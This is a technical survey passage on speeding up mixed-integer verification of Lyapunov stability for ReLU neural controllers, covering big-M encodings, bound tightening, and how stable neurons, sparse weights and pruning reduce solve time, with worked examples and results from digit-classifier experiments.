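# Stable ReLU neurons, sparse weights and small networks for faster mixed-integer verification of neural controllers

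## Why proving that a neural controller is stable takes so long

A neural controller is a neural network that steers a physical system. At each moment it reads the system's state (for a pendulum, the angle and angular speed) and computes a control input, such as the torque of a motor. Engineers usually train these networks in simulation, often with very good results. But even many good simulations don't prove that the pendulum will come to rest upright from every starting state in some range. In 1892, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how to prove this kind of convergence with a single suitable function of the state.

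Lyapunov's method becomes a heavy computation when the system includes a neural network, because software has to check an inequality at every state in a region. For networks built from ReLU neurons, the most common kind, it can do so by solving a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solving time can rise steeply with the size of the networks. It can also differ greatly between two controllers that perform about equally well, so people try to train networks that can be checked quickly.

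### The Lyapunov conditions

At each time step t, the system has a state vector x(t) and receives a control input u(t). The dynamics f give the next state, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)). A controller π computes the input from the current state, u(t) = π(x(t)). The system and its controller together form the closed loop, x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))). An equilibrium is a state that the closed loop maps to itself, and we can shift coordinates to place it at x = 0. Closed-loop stability means that the state converges to this equilibrium.

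A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state, a bit like an energy. In the form that Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, use for a region B around the equilibrium, the conditions are:

1. V(0) = 0.
2. V(x) > 0 for every other x in B.
3. V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every other x in B.

The system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) is a simple one-dimensional example. With no control, a state of 1 grows to 1.2, then 1.44, then about 1.73. The controller u = −0.7x turns the closed loop into x(t+1) = 0.5x(t). The function V(x) = |x| is zero at zero and positive elsewhere, and one step changes it by |0.5x| − |x| = −0.5|x|, which is negative for every nonzero x. All three conditions hold, so every trajectory converges to zero. The proof requires no simulation because it compares each state only with the next one.

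For a nonlinear system the check covers a bounded region, usually a box around the equilibrium. This is the verified region B, and it is tempting to conclude that every state in it converges. That doesn't follow. Suppose the closed loop is x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁ + 3x₂ and x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂, with V = |x₁| + 10|x₂|. V falls at every step. Yet if B is the square from −1 to 1 in both variables, the state (1, 1) moves to (3.5, 0.5), outside B, where nobody has checked anything. (This particular system happens to converge from there too. A nonlinear one might not.)

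The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges. To certify part of it, one picks a level c and keeps only the states with V(x) < c, which form a sublevel set of V. In the example, c = 1 works because V is at least 1 everywhere outside the square and only decreases along a trajectory, so a trajectory that starts with V below 1 can never leave the square. However, this sublevel set is a thin diamond that covers only 5% of the square.

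In discrete time, the state can jump from inside B to outside it without landing on the boundary. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, took c from the minimum of V on the boundary of B, which in general does not guarantee that the state stays in B. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, take the minimum over a shell around B, wide enough to contain every state that one step can reach, and prove that any smaller c gives a set no trajectory leaves. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use the verifier to confirm directly that the next state stays in B.

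### What samples miss

Training adjusts π and V, both usually neural networks, until the conditions hold at each sampled state. Even if the samples are dense, the conditions could still fail between them.

A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such neurons is a piecewise-linear function: flat pieces that meet at kinks, one kink wherever some neuron switches on or off. The controller u = −0.7x takes two neurons, −0.7·ReLU(x) + 0.7·ReLU(−x). Now add three more:

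10·ReLU(x − 0.51) − 20·ReLU(x − 0.55) + 10·ReLU(x − 0.59)

The addition is zero everywhere except between 0.51 and 0.59, where it makes a spike 0.4 high. If we test the closed loop at −1, −0.9, −0.8 and so on up to 1, condition 3 holds at every sample except the equilibrium, which is exempt. But the state 0.55 moves to 0.675, so V rises there. Worse, a state near 0.537 maps exactly to itself, so a system that starts there stays there.

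A finer grid would catch this spike but miss a narrower one. Grids also grow quickly with the number of state variables. At a hundred points per axis, a system with six state variables needs a trillion points. The problem also arises outside contrived examples. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) say in *Hyperlyve* that a learned V needs a separate formal check because of the gaps between samples. Dai and colleagues suspect that training on their hardest task overfitted to the samples while the conditions failed badly elsewhere.

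### The train-and-verify loop

A verifier does the separate check. For condition 3, it searches B for the state x that maximizes V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x). If the maximum is negative, the condition holds on all of B, and if it is positive, that x is a counterexample.

The stability condition is hard to check at the equilibrium because the change in V there is exactly zero, and numerical solvers cannot distinguish zero from a slightly positive value. Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, exclude a small box around the equilibrium from the check. They prove that, under some further assumptions, trajectories still end up arbitrarily close to the equilibrium if the box is small enough. Dai and colleagues require a decrease proportional to V, so that the largest violation for a valid pair is zero, and accept violations within a tiny tolerance.

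Training and verification then alternate. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) describes a "learner" that proposes a function V from samples and a mixed-integer verifier that either certifies V or returns a state where it fails. The learner adds that state to its samples for the next attempt. Dai and colleagues train the controller as well, so each round adds the verifier's counterexamples to the training set and then runs gradient descent on the networks for both V and the controller. The loop ends when the verifier finds no counterexample.

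A counterexample rules out the pair (π, V), but the closed loop may still be stable. Yarbrough and colleagues give a continuous-time example in which the system's trajectories converge but an eight-neuron candidate V violates the conditions in ten of its sixteen linear pieces. A good controller may therefore go through several rounds before it is proved stable.

The number of rounds depends on the form of V. On an inverted pendulum, Ledesma Martin and Pauli needed an average of 5.4 rounds when V was a plain ReLU network, and 9.4 for a variant with an added term that makes V positive by construction. With a PLNet, an architecture that keeps V between two quadratic functions, one round was enough in all five runs. Each round requires solving many programs, because the verifier divides B into cells and handles them one at a time.

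Wu and colleagues call the MILP verifier a "significant bottleneck" and keep it out of most of the loop. They search for counterexamples by gradient ascent, which is fast but can overlook some, and run the verifier only after that search. When they used the verifier to find all the counterexamples instead, the average time on the pendulum rose from about 8 seconds to more than 300, and the success rate fell from 100% to 80%.

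Yang and colleagues go further and run the slow verifier only after training. Speed matters less when the verifier doesn't run many times, but the final check can still be slow. Theirs took 8.9 hours for one controller, which flies a drone in a vertical plane using lidar readings. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, attribute the long check to training on individual counterexamples, which does nothing to make the final proof easier. They put the verifier's bounds into the training loss and cut the check to 0.8 hours. Both figures come from a verifier that splits the state region on a graphics processor and uses no MILP, so they can't be used to estimate MILP times, but they show how much the network itself can affect verification time.

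### Branch and bound

In a MILP, each ReLU neuron that might be on at some points in B and off at others gets a binary variable, 1 for on and 0 for off. A few linear inequalities, called the big-M encoding, tie this variable to the neuron's input. Once every binary variable has a value, what remains is a linear program, which solvers handle quickly. The difficulty is the number of combinations of values, and branch and bound is the standard way to avoid trying them all.

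To illustrate with the napkin example, let B be the interval from −1 to 1 and require a decrease of at least 10% per step. The violation to maximize is then |0.5x| − 0.9|x|. An absolute value has two linear pieces, as a ReLU neuron does, so a binary variable encodes the sign of the next state, 0.5x.

The solver first relaxes the problem by letting the binary variable take any value between 0 and 1. When the variable is one half, the linear constraints allow the value used for |0.5x| to be as large as 0.5 even at x = 0, where it should be zero. The relaxed maximum is then 0.5, which is an upper bound on the true violation. Because this bound is positive, it doesn't show whether a violation exists.

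The solver therefore splits the problem into two subproblems by the sign of the next state. In the first, the next state is zero or positive and x is between 0 and 1. The violation is then exactly 0.5x − 0.9x = −0.4x, which reaches its maximum of 0 at the equilibrium. The second subproblem is the mirror image. Since neither can contain a positive violation, the solver discards both, and the proof is complete after three linear programs.

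With more binary variables, the solver repeats this procedure. It relaxes a subproblem and computes its bound. If the bound rules out any violation, or any violation larger than one already found, the solver discards the subproblem. Otherwise, it splits the subproblem on another variable. The splits form a tree, and the solver can skip everything below a discarded subproblem.

In the worst case, no bound is good enough to rule out a subproblem until every binary variable has a value. Each variable then doubles the number of final subproblems, because every earlier combination now comes in an "on" and an "off" version. Ten variables give 1,024 final subproblems, and thirty give about a billion. Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking the continuous-time Lyapunov conditions for a ReLU network V is co-NP-complete. A single state that violates the conditions is enough to show that a candidate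 V fails, but every known algorithm that can confirm all valid candidates takes exponential time in the worst case.

Typical runs do far better, partly because most on/off combinations never occur. The spiked controller above has five neurons and so 32 possible combinations, but its line of states has only five linear pieces. Yarbrough and colleagues examined a larger network, with eight inputs and 512 neurons, and found 6.4 million pieces in the region they examined, although about 10¹⁵⁴ combinations are possible. Another of their networks, with 128 neurons, has 734 pieces.

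Hanin and Rolnick showed that for random networks, the expected number of pieces grows roughly like mᵖ/p!, where m is the number of neurons and p the number of state variables. With 100 neurons, that is 5,000 pieces for two state variables and about 1.4 billion for six. The on/off patterns are therefore much less of a problem for a pendulum than for a drone, which has more state variables.

The other reason is that the solver can discard subproblems early. If it drops one after five splits in a tree with thirty binary variables, it avoids about 33 million final subproblems. Dai and colleagues, whose solver also adds inequalities to tighten the relaxations, report that it explores far fewer subproblems than the worst case. They still name solving these programs as the speed bottleneck of their method. A solver can discard subproblems earlier when the relaxations are tighter, and their tightness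 depends on the network.

### Two senses of "stable"

The word "stable" has two unrelated meanings in this field. A closed loop is stable if its state converges to the equilibrium. A neuron is stable if proven bounds on its input show that it is always active or always inactive throughout B. Ledesma Martin and Pauli note that a stable neuron needs no binary variable. A neuron is unstable if its bounds lie on both sides of zero.

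Neuron stability and closed-loop stability do not imply each other. The two neurons that make up u = −0.7x both switch at x = 0, so both are unstable, but the closed loop converges. A controller that always outputs zero has no switching neurons, yet the state grows by 20% a step. Neuron stability also depends on the region. If B shrinks to the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, the three neurons behind the spike become stable because none of them turns on there.

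Three changes to the networks themselves could make verification faster. Regularizers, which are penalty terms in the training loss, can keep more neurons from switching between active and inactive, and these stable neurons need no binary variables. Sparse weights, many of which are exactly zero, make the solver's linear programs smaller and can tighten the bounds on each neuron's input. Narrower networks have fewer neurons, but they may be too simple to control the system or to serve as V.

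## How a closed loop becomes a mixed-integer program, and where its binary variables come from

Writing a closed loop as a MILP requires a binary variable for each kink, a point where a piecewise-linear function changes slope. Every ReLU neuron has a kink, and so do other parts of the loop, such as the limits on a motor's torque. Most of the kinks lie outside the controller. In Dai and colleagues' verifier, the controller network accounts for less than a fifth of the binary variables.

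### One neuron, one binary variable

Let z be the input of a ReLU neuron and y its output, so that y = max(z, 0). Suppose we know that z stays between l and u for every state in B, with l negative and u positive. (Here a bare u means this upper bound, and u(t) means the control input.) The big-M encoding expresses the neuron with a binary variable a and four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
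- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

Setting a to 0 turns y ≤ u·a into y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 forces the output to be zero. The condition y ≥ z then requires z to be zero or negative, as it should be when the neuron is off, and the last inequality reduces to z ≥ l, which holds anyway. Setting a to 1 turns the last inequality into y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z forces y = z. Then y ≥ 0 requires z to be zero or positive, and y ≤ u·a reduces to z ≤ u, which also holds anyway. Whichever feasible value of a the solver chooses, the constraints force y to equal the ReLU output, max(0, z).

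The name comes from writing one large constant M in place of the l and u used here. Any large enough constant gives a correct encoding, but the choice greatly affects speed. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) built a verifier for image classifiers and tested replacing l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. On a classifier of handwritten digits, the average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600. Nearly all of the extra time went into computing the bounds.

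A stable neuron needs no binary variable. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always active, and the equation y = z replaces all four inequalities. If u is at most 0, the output is always zero, and the neuron drops out of the program along with its outgoing weights. Dai and colleagues use leaky ReLU neurons, which multiply a negative input by a constant c between 0 and 1 instead of replacing it with zero. Their encoding has the same form, with one binary variable per unstable neuron. An always-inactive leaky neuron also needs no binary variable, but it stays in the program as the equation y = cz.

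The constants l and u also determine how loose the relaxation is when the solver lets a take any value between 0 and 1. The four inequalities then allow every point (z, y) in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The error is largest at z = 0, where the output should be zero but can reach −lu/(u − l). This maximum is 0.5 for bounds of −1 and 1, 5 for −10 and 10, and only about 0.1 for −0.1 and 10. A neuron with one bound close to zero therefore adds little error to the relaxation, even if the other bound is large.

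Tjeng and colleagues point out that this triangle is the tightest convex fit to the neuron if we know only z's bounds. In a network we know more, because z is a weighted sum of other neurons' outputs. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn note in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) that the relaxed program for a whole network is looser than it could be, and that extra inequalities can tighten it.

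### Norms and input limits

With the equilibrium shifted to zero, the Lyapunov function of Dai and colleagues is V(x) = φ(x) − φ(0) + |Rx|₁, where φ is a neural network, R is a matrix, and the 1-norm |Rx|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Rx. The network term φ(x) − φ(0) alone would rarely work as a Lyapunov function, because the equilibrium most likely lies inside a region where this term is linear, and a linear function that is positive on one side of the equilibrium is negative on the other. The norm is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium, so a large enough R makes V positive nearby.

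Each absolute value has a kink at zero. Let r be one entry of Rx, with bounds l and u on either side of zero, and let s be its absolute value. The encoding is:

- s ≥ r
- s ≥ −r
- s ≤ r − 2l·(1 − a)
- s ≤ −r + 2u·a

With a = 1 the inequalities force s = r, and with a = 0 they force s = −r. Regularizers can't help much here, because every entry of Rx is zero at the equilibrium and takes both signs around it. Its bounds therefore lie on both sides of zero however one trains R.

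The other extra kinks come from the physical limits on the control input. A motor can't deliver more than its maximum torque, so Dai and colleagues clamp the controller's output: anything above the highest allowed value "hi" becomes hi, anything below the lowest allowed value "lo" becomes lo, and everything in between passes unchanged. For a raw output p, two ReLU neurons do this exactly:

clamp(p) = hi − ReLU(hi − lo − ReLU(p − lo))

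With limits of −1 and 1, a raw output p of 3 gives an inner ReLU of 4 and an outer ReLU of 0, so the clamped output is 1. A raw output of −3 gives 0 and 2, so the clamped output is −1, and a raw output of 0.4 is unchanged. The clamp adds up to two binary variables per control input. If the bounds on p lie within the limits, both neurons are stable and the clamp adds none. But such a controller would never use its full torque anywhere in B, which could make it perform worse. Dai and colleagues think their controllers beat a standard linear design partly because they account for the input limits.

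### Two programs, and V twice

Setting the output variables of each part equal to the input variables of the next joins the parts into a chain. Schwan and colleagues prove that this chain can still be written as a mixed-integer program. Its binary variables are those of all the parts combined.

Dai and colleagues solve two programs. One checks that V is positive:

maximize ε₁|Rx|₁ − V(x) over all x in B

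The other checks that V decreases:

maximize V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) + ε₂V(x(t)) over all x(t) in B

The constants ε₁ and ε₂ are small and positive. MILP solvers can't handle strict inequalities such as V(x) > 0, so Dai and colleagues instead require V(x) to be at least ε₁|Rx|₁. They prove that this loses no generality, since any positive piecewise-linear V meets the requirement once it is scaled up enough. The conditions hold on all of B if both maxima are zero. If not, the solver usually returns several counterexamples, including the worst one.

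The positivity program contains one copy of V and nothing else. The decrease program is much larger, and its parts are, in order:

1. The state x(t), as a set of continuous variables limited to B.
2. The controller network, which computes a raw output from x(t).
3. The clamp, which turns the raw output into u(t).
4. The dynamics, which give x(t+1). Dai and colleagues represent them with a third neural network, trained on simulations of the system.
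5. V at x(t).
6. V at x(t+1).

The two copies of V have the same weights but need separate variables, because a neuron may be on at x(t) and off at x(t+1). Wu and colleagues' program also contains every layer of V twice. They formulate it as a feasibility problem in which the solver looks for any state where V fails to fall by a set margin, so it can stop at the first counterexample.

The same neuron of V can also be stable in one copy and unstable in the other. For example, if the closed loop is x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) on the interval from −1 to 1, the neuron ReLU(x − 0.6) is unstable at x(t), because it switches on above 0.6. At x(t+1) it is always inactive, because the next state never exceeds 0.5. Another neuron can be stable at x(t) and unstable at x(t+1), because the next state may lie outside B. A penalty computed only for V over B therefore covers only the copy at x(t).

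Some designs make V positive by construction, which leaves only the decrease program. The usual quadratic functions can't be encoded in a MILP, so Wang, Andersson and Tron (2024), in *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search*, instead use a ReLU network that increases along every straight line away from the equilibrium. They report about half the training time of Dai and colleagues' method and attribute this to searching a smaller set of candidate functions. Dropping the positivity program can't explain much of the speedup, because that program has only about a third as many binary variables as the decrease program.

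### Counting the binary variables

Dai and colleagues list the hidden-layer sizes of their networks but not the number of binary variables in their programs. For the inverted pendulum, the dynamics network has two layers of 5 neurons, the controller two layers of 2, and V layers of 8, 4 and 4. The table below gives counts calculated from those sizes. It assigns every neuron a binary variable, as if no bounds had shown any of them to be stable. It also assumes that R is square, with one row per state variable, which matches the formula they use to construct it.

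| Decrease program | Dynamics | Controller | V, both copies | Norms | Clamp | Total | Controller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 10 | 4 | 2 × 16 = 32 | 4 | 2 | 52 | 8% |
| 2D quadrotor | 14 | 10 | 2 × 24 = 48 | 12 | 4 | 88 | 11% |
| 3D quadrotor | 20 | 24 | 2 × 36 = 72 | 24 | 8 | 148 | 16% |

The quadrotors are drones with four or, in the 2D model, two propellers. The 2D one moves only in a vertical plane and has six state variables, while the 3D one has twelve. The norms appear in both copies of V, so they cost twice the number of state variables. (A more economical encoding could leave out the norm's binary variables at x(t). The solver gains by making that norm small, so s ≥ r and s ≥ −r are enough to give it the right value. This would save 2, 6 and 12 variables.)

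Training every neuron in the controller network to be stable would remove only 4 of the pendulum's 52 binary variables and 24 of the 3D quadrotor's 148. Making half the neurons of V stable in both copies would remove more in all three tasks (16, 24 and 36).

The controller may still matter more than its share of the binary variables suggests. Removing 24 binary variables would cut the worst-case work by a factor of about 17 million. The controller also comes early in the chain, so loose bounds on its neurons can loosen the bounds on everything after it. The clamp limits this effect by keeping u(t) between lo and hi.

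The shares also depend on the form of V. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* uses a quadratic V, which has no neurons. If the system is linear, every binary variable in such a program comes from the controller. Schwan and colleagues also use no Lyapunov network. They compare the neural controller with a slower one already known to be stabilizing, and use a mixed-integer program to bound the largest difference between the two controllers' outputs. Advice about which network to simplify therefore doesn't transfer from one verifier to another without a new count of the binary variables.

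### Replacing the dynamics with affine bounds

Encoding the dynamics doesn't have to add binary variables. Wu and colleagues, and later Ledesma Martin and Pauli, use the system's equations to compute two affine functions (linear functions plus a constant) for every state variable in each cell of the verified region. These functions are lower and upper bounds on the variable's next value, and the program requires only that x(t+1) lie between them.

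The only nonlinear term in a pendulum's equations is the sine of its angle θ. For a cell where θ is between 0 and 0.5 radians, sin θ lies between the lines 0.958θ and θ, which are at most 0.021 apart. If the cell extends to a quarter turn, the lines are 0.636θ and θ, and the gap grows to 0.57. Smaller cells give tighter bounds but require solving more programs.

Affine bounds allow next states that the real system would never reach, so the program's maximum is an upper bound on the true violation. If the maximum is negative, the proof is sound. A positive maximum may come from a false counterexample, and one then has to divide the cell further or retrain. The program of Dai and colleagues is exact, but only for their dynamics network, which approximates the physical equations. A proof from affine bounds applies to the equations directly.

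Without the dynamics, the totals in the table fall to 42, 74 and 128 binary variables. The controller's share rises to between 10% and 19%, and the two copies of V still contain more than half of the binary variables in every task.

### Computing l and u

All of this assumes that someone has computed l and u for every neuron. The fastest method is interval arithmetic. Suppose a neuron has the input z = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + b, and each yⱼ lies between known limits pⱼ and qⱼ. Then:

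- l = b + the sum of the smaller of wⱼpⱼ and wⱼqⱼ over all j
- u = b + the sum of the larger of wⱼpⱼ and wⱼqⱼ over all j

The calculation starts with the box B and passes through the networks once. At each neuron, replacing any negative bound on z with zero gives the limits on the output, which are then used to bound the next layer. Ledesma Martin and Pauli write the rule for bounding z in terms of the midpoint and half-width of each interval. The half-width of z is then the sum of the inputs' half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, so large weights make wide intervals whatever their signs.

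Interval arithmetic gives valid bounds, but they can be very loose because it treats the inputs of a neuron as independent. Take the earlier system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) and its two-neuron controller, −0.7·ReLU(x) + 0.7·ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1. Both neurons have outputs between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts u(t) between −0.7 and 0.7. Adding 1.2x, which lies between −1.2 and 1.2, gives a next state between −1.9 and 1.9. The actual next state is 0.5x, which stays between −0.5 and 0.5. The upper bound of 1.9 is too high because it adds the largest value of 1.2x, which occurs at x = 1, to the largest control input, which occurs at x = −1.

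Linear programs can account for such dependencies. For each neuron, one program maximizes the input to find u and another minimizes it to find l, both subject to all upstream constraints with the binary variables relaxed. In the example, x now has the same value in every term, and only the two controller neurons are approximated. The largest next state the linear program allows is 0.5, at x = 1, which in this case is the true maximum. In general, these bounds are looser than the true ones, but never looser than those from interval arithmetic if both methods start from the same limits.

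One can also keep the binary variables integer and solve a MILP for each bound, which gives the exact bound if the solver finishes. But deep in the chain, one of these programs can be almost as hard to solve as the verification problem. Tjeng and colleagues point out that one can stop the solver early, because the best bound it has proved so far is still valid.

Linear bound propagation falls between interval arithmetic and linear programming. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses this method, which carries a linear function of the input through the layers instead of a pair of constants. Terms that depend on the same state variable can then partly cancel, and the method doesn't require a separate linear program for every neuron.

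Loose bounds do harm in two ways. First, they make more neurons count as unstable. Suppose V contains the neuron ReLU(x − 1). At x(t+1) its true input lies between −1.5 and −0.5, so it is always inactive. Interval arithmetic only bounds the input between −2.9 and 0.9, so the neuron gets a binary variable it doesn't need. This happens often in practice. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) found that plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable neurons in the third layer of their digit classifiers by 128.5%.

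Loose bounds also weaken the relaxation for the neurons that really are unstable. With V(x) = |x| and a required decrease of 10% per step, the relaxed maximum violation is 0.5 when the next state has its exact bounds, but 1.9 when its bounds are −1.9 and 1.9. The true maximum is zero in both cases, so the looser bounds leave the solver a larger gap to close by splitting.

Both effects get worse with depth, because each layer's bounds are computed from the loose bounds of the layer before it. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) finds that bounds from interval arithmetic typically grow exponentially with the number of layers. The networks in the table have at most three hidden layers each, but computing V at x(t+1) takes nine layers in a row: two in the controller, two in the clamp, two in the dynamics and three in V. The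 second copy of V comes last, so its bounds are likely to be the loosest.

Tighter bounds take longer to compute. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual compromise of solving a relaxed minimization and a relaxed maximization for each neuron. For the 3D quadrotor, that could mean solving 296 linear programs before starting the main program. A train-and-verify loop changes the weights every round, so it has to recompute the bounds each time. *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues, 2023) studies when tighter bounds are worth the extra computation.

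Tjeng and colleagues avoid much of the computation by using slower methods only where they can help. They start with interval arithmetic and use linear programs only for neurons that it has not shown to be stable. They stop as soon as a bound shows that a neuron is stable, because a tighter bound would not change the encoding. For a first layer that reads its inputs from a box, they use only interval arithmetic, because the inputs are independent and the bounds are already exact.

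### Three drivers of solve time

The number of binary variables is the most obvious factor that affects verification time. It depends on how many neurons are unstable, which can be far fewer than the network contains. Tjeng and colleagues verified two digit classifiers with the same architecture and 4,804 neurons each, trained by different methods. One averaged 121 unstable neurons per image and took 3.5 seconds, while the other averaged 546 and took 136 seconds. A third classifier had 48,064 neurons, ten times as many, but only 312 of them were unstable and it took 46 seconds.

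However, the slowest classifier in the same comparison was one of the smallest. It had 500 neurons, of which 298 were unstable, and verifying it took 312 seconds per image. So the number of binary variables can't fully explain the differences in verification time. Part of the difference may be specific to classifiers. The verifier could rule out several of the ten digits from the bounds alone for the faster networks, but none for this one.

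The size of l and u also matters, because it determines how loose the relaxation is. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) treats it as equally important. The paper is about networks that replace a function that takes a lot of computation inside an optimization problem. A neuron with bounds of −0.01 and 0.01 and one with bounds of −10 and 10 each need a binary variable, but the worst relaxation error is 0.005 for the first and 5 for the second.

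A neuron's bounds l and u indicate how loose the relaxation is only when considered together with its outgoing weights. If we halve a neuron's incoming weights and constant and double its outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. The bounds and the relaxation error at the neuron are halved, but the outgoing weights double the error again, so the relaxation is exactly as loose as before. Plate and colleagues propose rescaling trained networks to shrink the constants in the encoding without changing the function. This may help with numerical accuracy, because solvers accept a binary variable as zero if it is within a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.00001 and u = 10,000, an inactive neuron could output 0.1.

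The remaining driver is the number of nonzero coefficients. Every nonzero weight is a coefficient in the constraints, which the solver works through in each linear program of the tree. If no weights are zero, the two copies of V contribute 976 weights to the 3D quadrotor's decrease program, and the controller contributes 352. Setting a weight to zero removes one coefficient, but it removes a whole neuron only if all the weights leading out of that neuron are zero. According to Tjeng and colleagues, removing tiny weights also helps because solvers run into numerical trouble when the coefficients in a program differ greatly in size.

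Neuron stability and weight sparsity can each increase without the other, but in practice the three drivers tend to change together. Under interval arithmetic, removing a weight narrows the bounds on the neuron it feeds and, in turn, on later neurons, which may make some of them stable. When a sparser network is faster to verify, the solve time alone therefore doesn't show whether the solver had smaller linear programs, tighter relaxations or fewer binary variables.

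## Weight sparsity and pruning

Trained networks usually contain unnecessary weights and neurons. Most measurements of how much removing them speeds up verification come from image classifiers and surrogate models, which are networks that replace a slow calculation inside an optimization problem. There is much less evidence from control.

### Four ways to simplify a network

During training, l1 regularization adds a penalty to the loss equal to the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, multiplied by a constant λ. If the rest of the loss for a single weight w is (w − a)²/2, the best value without the penalty is a. With the penalty, the best value is a − λ if a is larger than λ, and exactly zero if a lies between −λ and λ. For λ = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.4 and a weight of 0.05 becomes zero. A squared penalty, 0.1·w²/2, would shrink the weight of 0.05 only to about 0.045.

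This penalty affects all three drivers of solve time. Zero weights reduce the number of coefficients. Smaller weights also narrow the bounds from interval arithmetic, which can make a neuron stable. For example, a neuron with weights 0.4 and 0.3, a constant of 0.6, and two inputs between −1 and 1 has bounds of −0.1 and 1.3, so it is unstable. If both weights shrink by 0.1 and the constant stays the same, the bounds become 0.1 and 1.1, and the neuron is always active.

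Training moves the weights in small steps and tends to leave many of them very close to zero but not exactly zero. A second method therefore sets every weight below some threshold to zero after training. This reduces the number of coefficients but barely changes the bounds. It changes the network's function, but often only slightly. For example, if a neuron loses 100 incoming weights smaller than 0.001, and the inputs to those weights never exceed 1 in magnitude, the neuron's total input changes by less than 0.1. Pruning with a higher threshold changes the function more, so people usually retrain the network briefly afterwards, which is called fine-tuning.

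Pruning can also remove whole neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights. Removing an unstable neuron eliminates a binary variable as well as coefficients. It can also change the network's function a lot, so fine-tuning is usually necessary. Training a narrower network from the start can give the same final size, but pruning begins with a larger network that already works.

The last method replaces ReLUs that rarely switch with linear functions. Xiao and colleagues count how often each neuron is active on the training data. They replace its ReLU with zero if it is active on fewer than 10% of the inputs, and with the identity, y = z, if it is inactive on fewer than 10%. This directly removes the neuron's binary variable, but it also changes the network's function on inputs where the neuron would have been in its rarer state.

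### What sparsity did for digit classifiers

In the experiment that most later work cites, Xiao and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs). Each classifier had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a layer of 100 neurons. They used adversarial training, in which the training images are altered to cause mistakes. They then gave the exact MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues 120 seconds per test image to either prove that no change of up to ε in each pixel could alter the classifier's answer or find a change that did.

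For MNIST with ε = 0.1, they added the simplifications one at a time:

| Training method, cumulative | Test accuracy | Images proved robust | Unstable neurons | Time to build the MILP | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,517.9 | 651 s | 2,970 s |
| + l1 regularization | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505.3 | 79 s | 22.0 s |
| + zeroing weights below 0.001 | 98.99% | 89.13% | 502.7 | 19 s | 11.7 s |
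| + replacing rarely switching neurons | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278.2 | 10 s | 6.4 s |

The neuron counts and times are averages per image. The first row isn't directly comparable with the others, because verification was so slow that the researchers raised the time limit to 3,600 seconds and tried to verify only 100 images.

The average times in the first two rows differ by a factor of 135, but this isn't the true speedup, because images that run out of time are counted at the time limit. In the first row, 77 of the 100 images ran out of time, which accounts for about 2,800 of the 2,970 seconds, and how long they would have taken is unknown. The gain was still clearly very large, since the verifier went from proving 19% of the images robust with an hour for each to proving 82% with two minutes for each. The number of unstable neurons also fell by two thirds, so we can't tell from this step how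 much of the gain came from sparsity itself.

The third row does separate the two. Zeroing the small weights cut the average solve time from 22.0 to 11.7 seconds, while the number of unstable neurons fell by only 0.5%. The solver had almost the same binary variables to branch on, so most of the gain must have had another source, most likely smaller linear programs. Zeroing these weights may also have avoided some of the numerical trouble that very small coefficients cause. The time to build each program, most of which goes into computing bounds, fell by a factor of four.

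Much of that halving came from a drop in the share of images that timed out, from about 14% to 6%. The average time for images that finished fell only from about 6 seconds to 5, although the second average includes some harder images that had previously timed out.

Replacing the rarely switching neurons cut both the number of unstable neurons and the solve time by 45%. All the steps together reduced accuracy by 0.23 percentage points. To keep this loss small, the researchers had chosen λ by searching for the strongest penalty that did not hurt test accuracy.

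The same method was much less effective on photographs. With ε = 8/255, a CIFAR-10 classifier with all three simplifications still had 666 unstable neurons per image, and the verifier proved only 7% of the images robust. Xiao and colleagues then added their RS loss, which directly penalizes unstable neurons.

Their starting point already favored sparsity somewhat. In a network without ReLU neurons, changing each input by up to ε can change an output by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training against such changes penalizes the same quantity as l1 regularization. Training on ordinary simulations doesn't penalize this quantity, so an explicit penalty might do more for controllers trained that way, but no experiment in this literature has tested this.

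### Removing weights versus removing neurons

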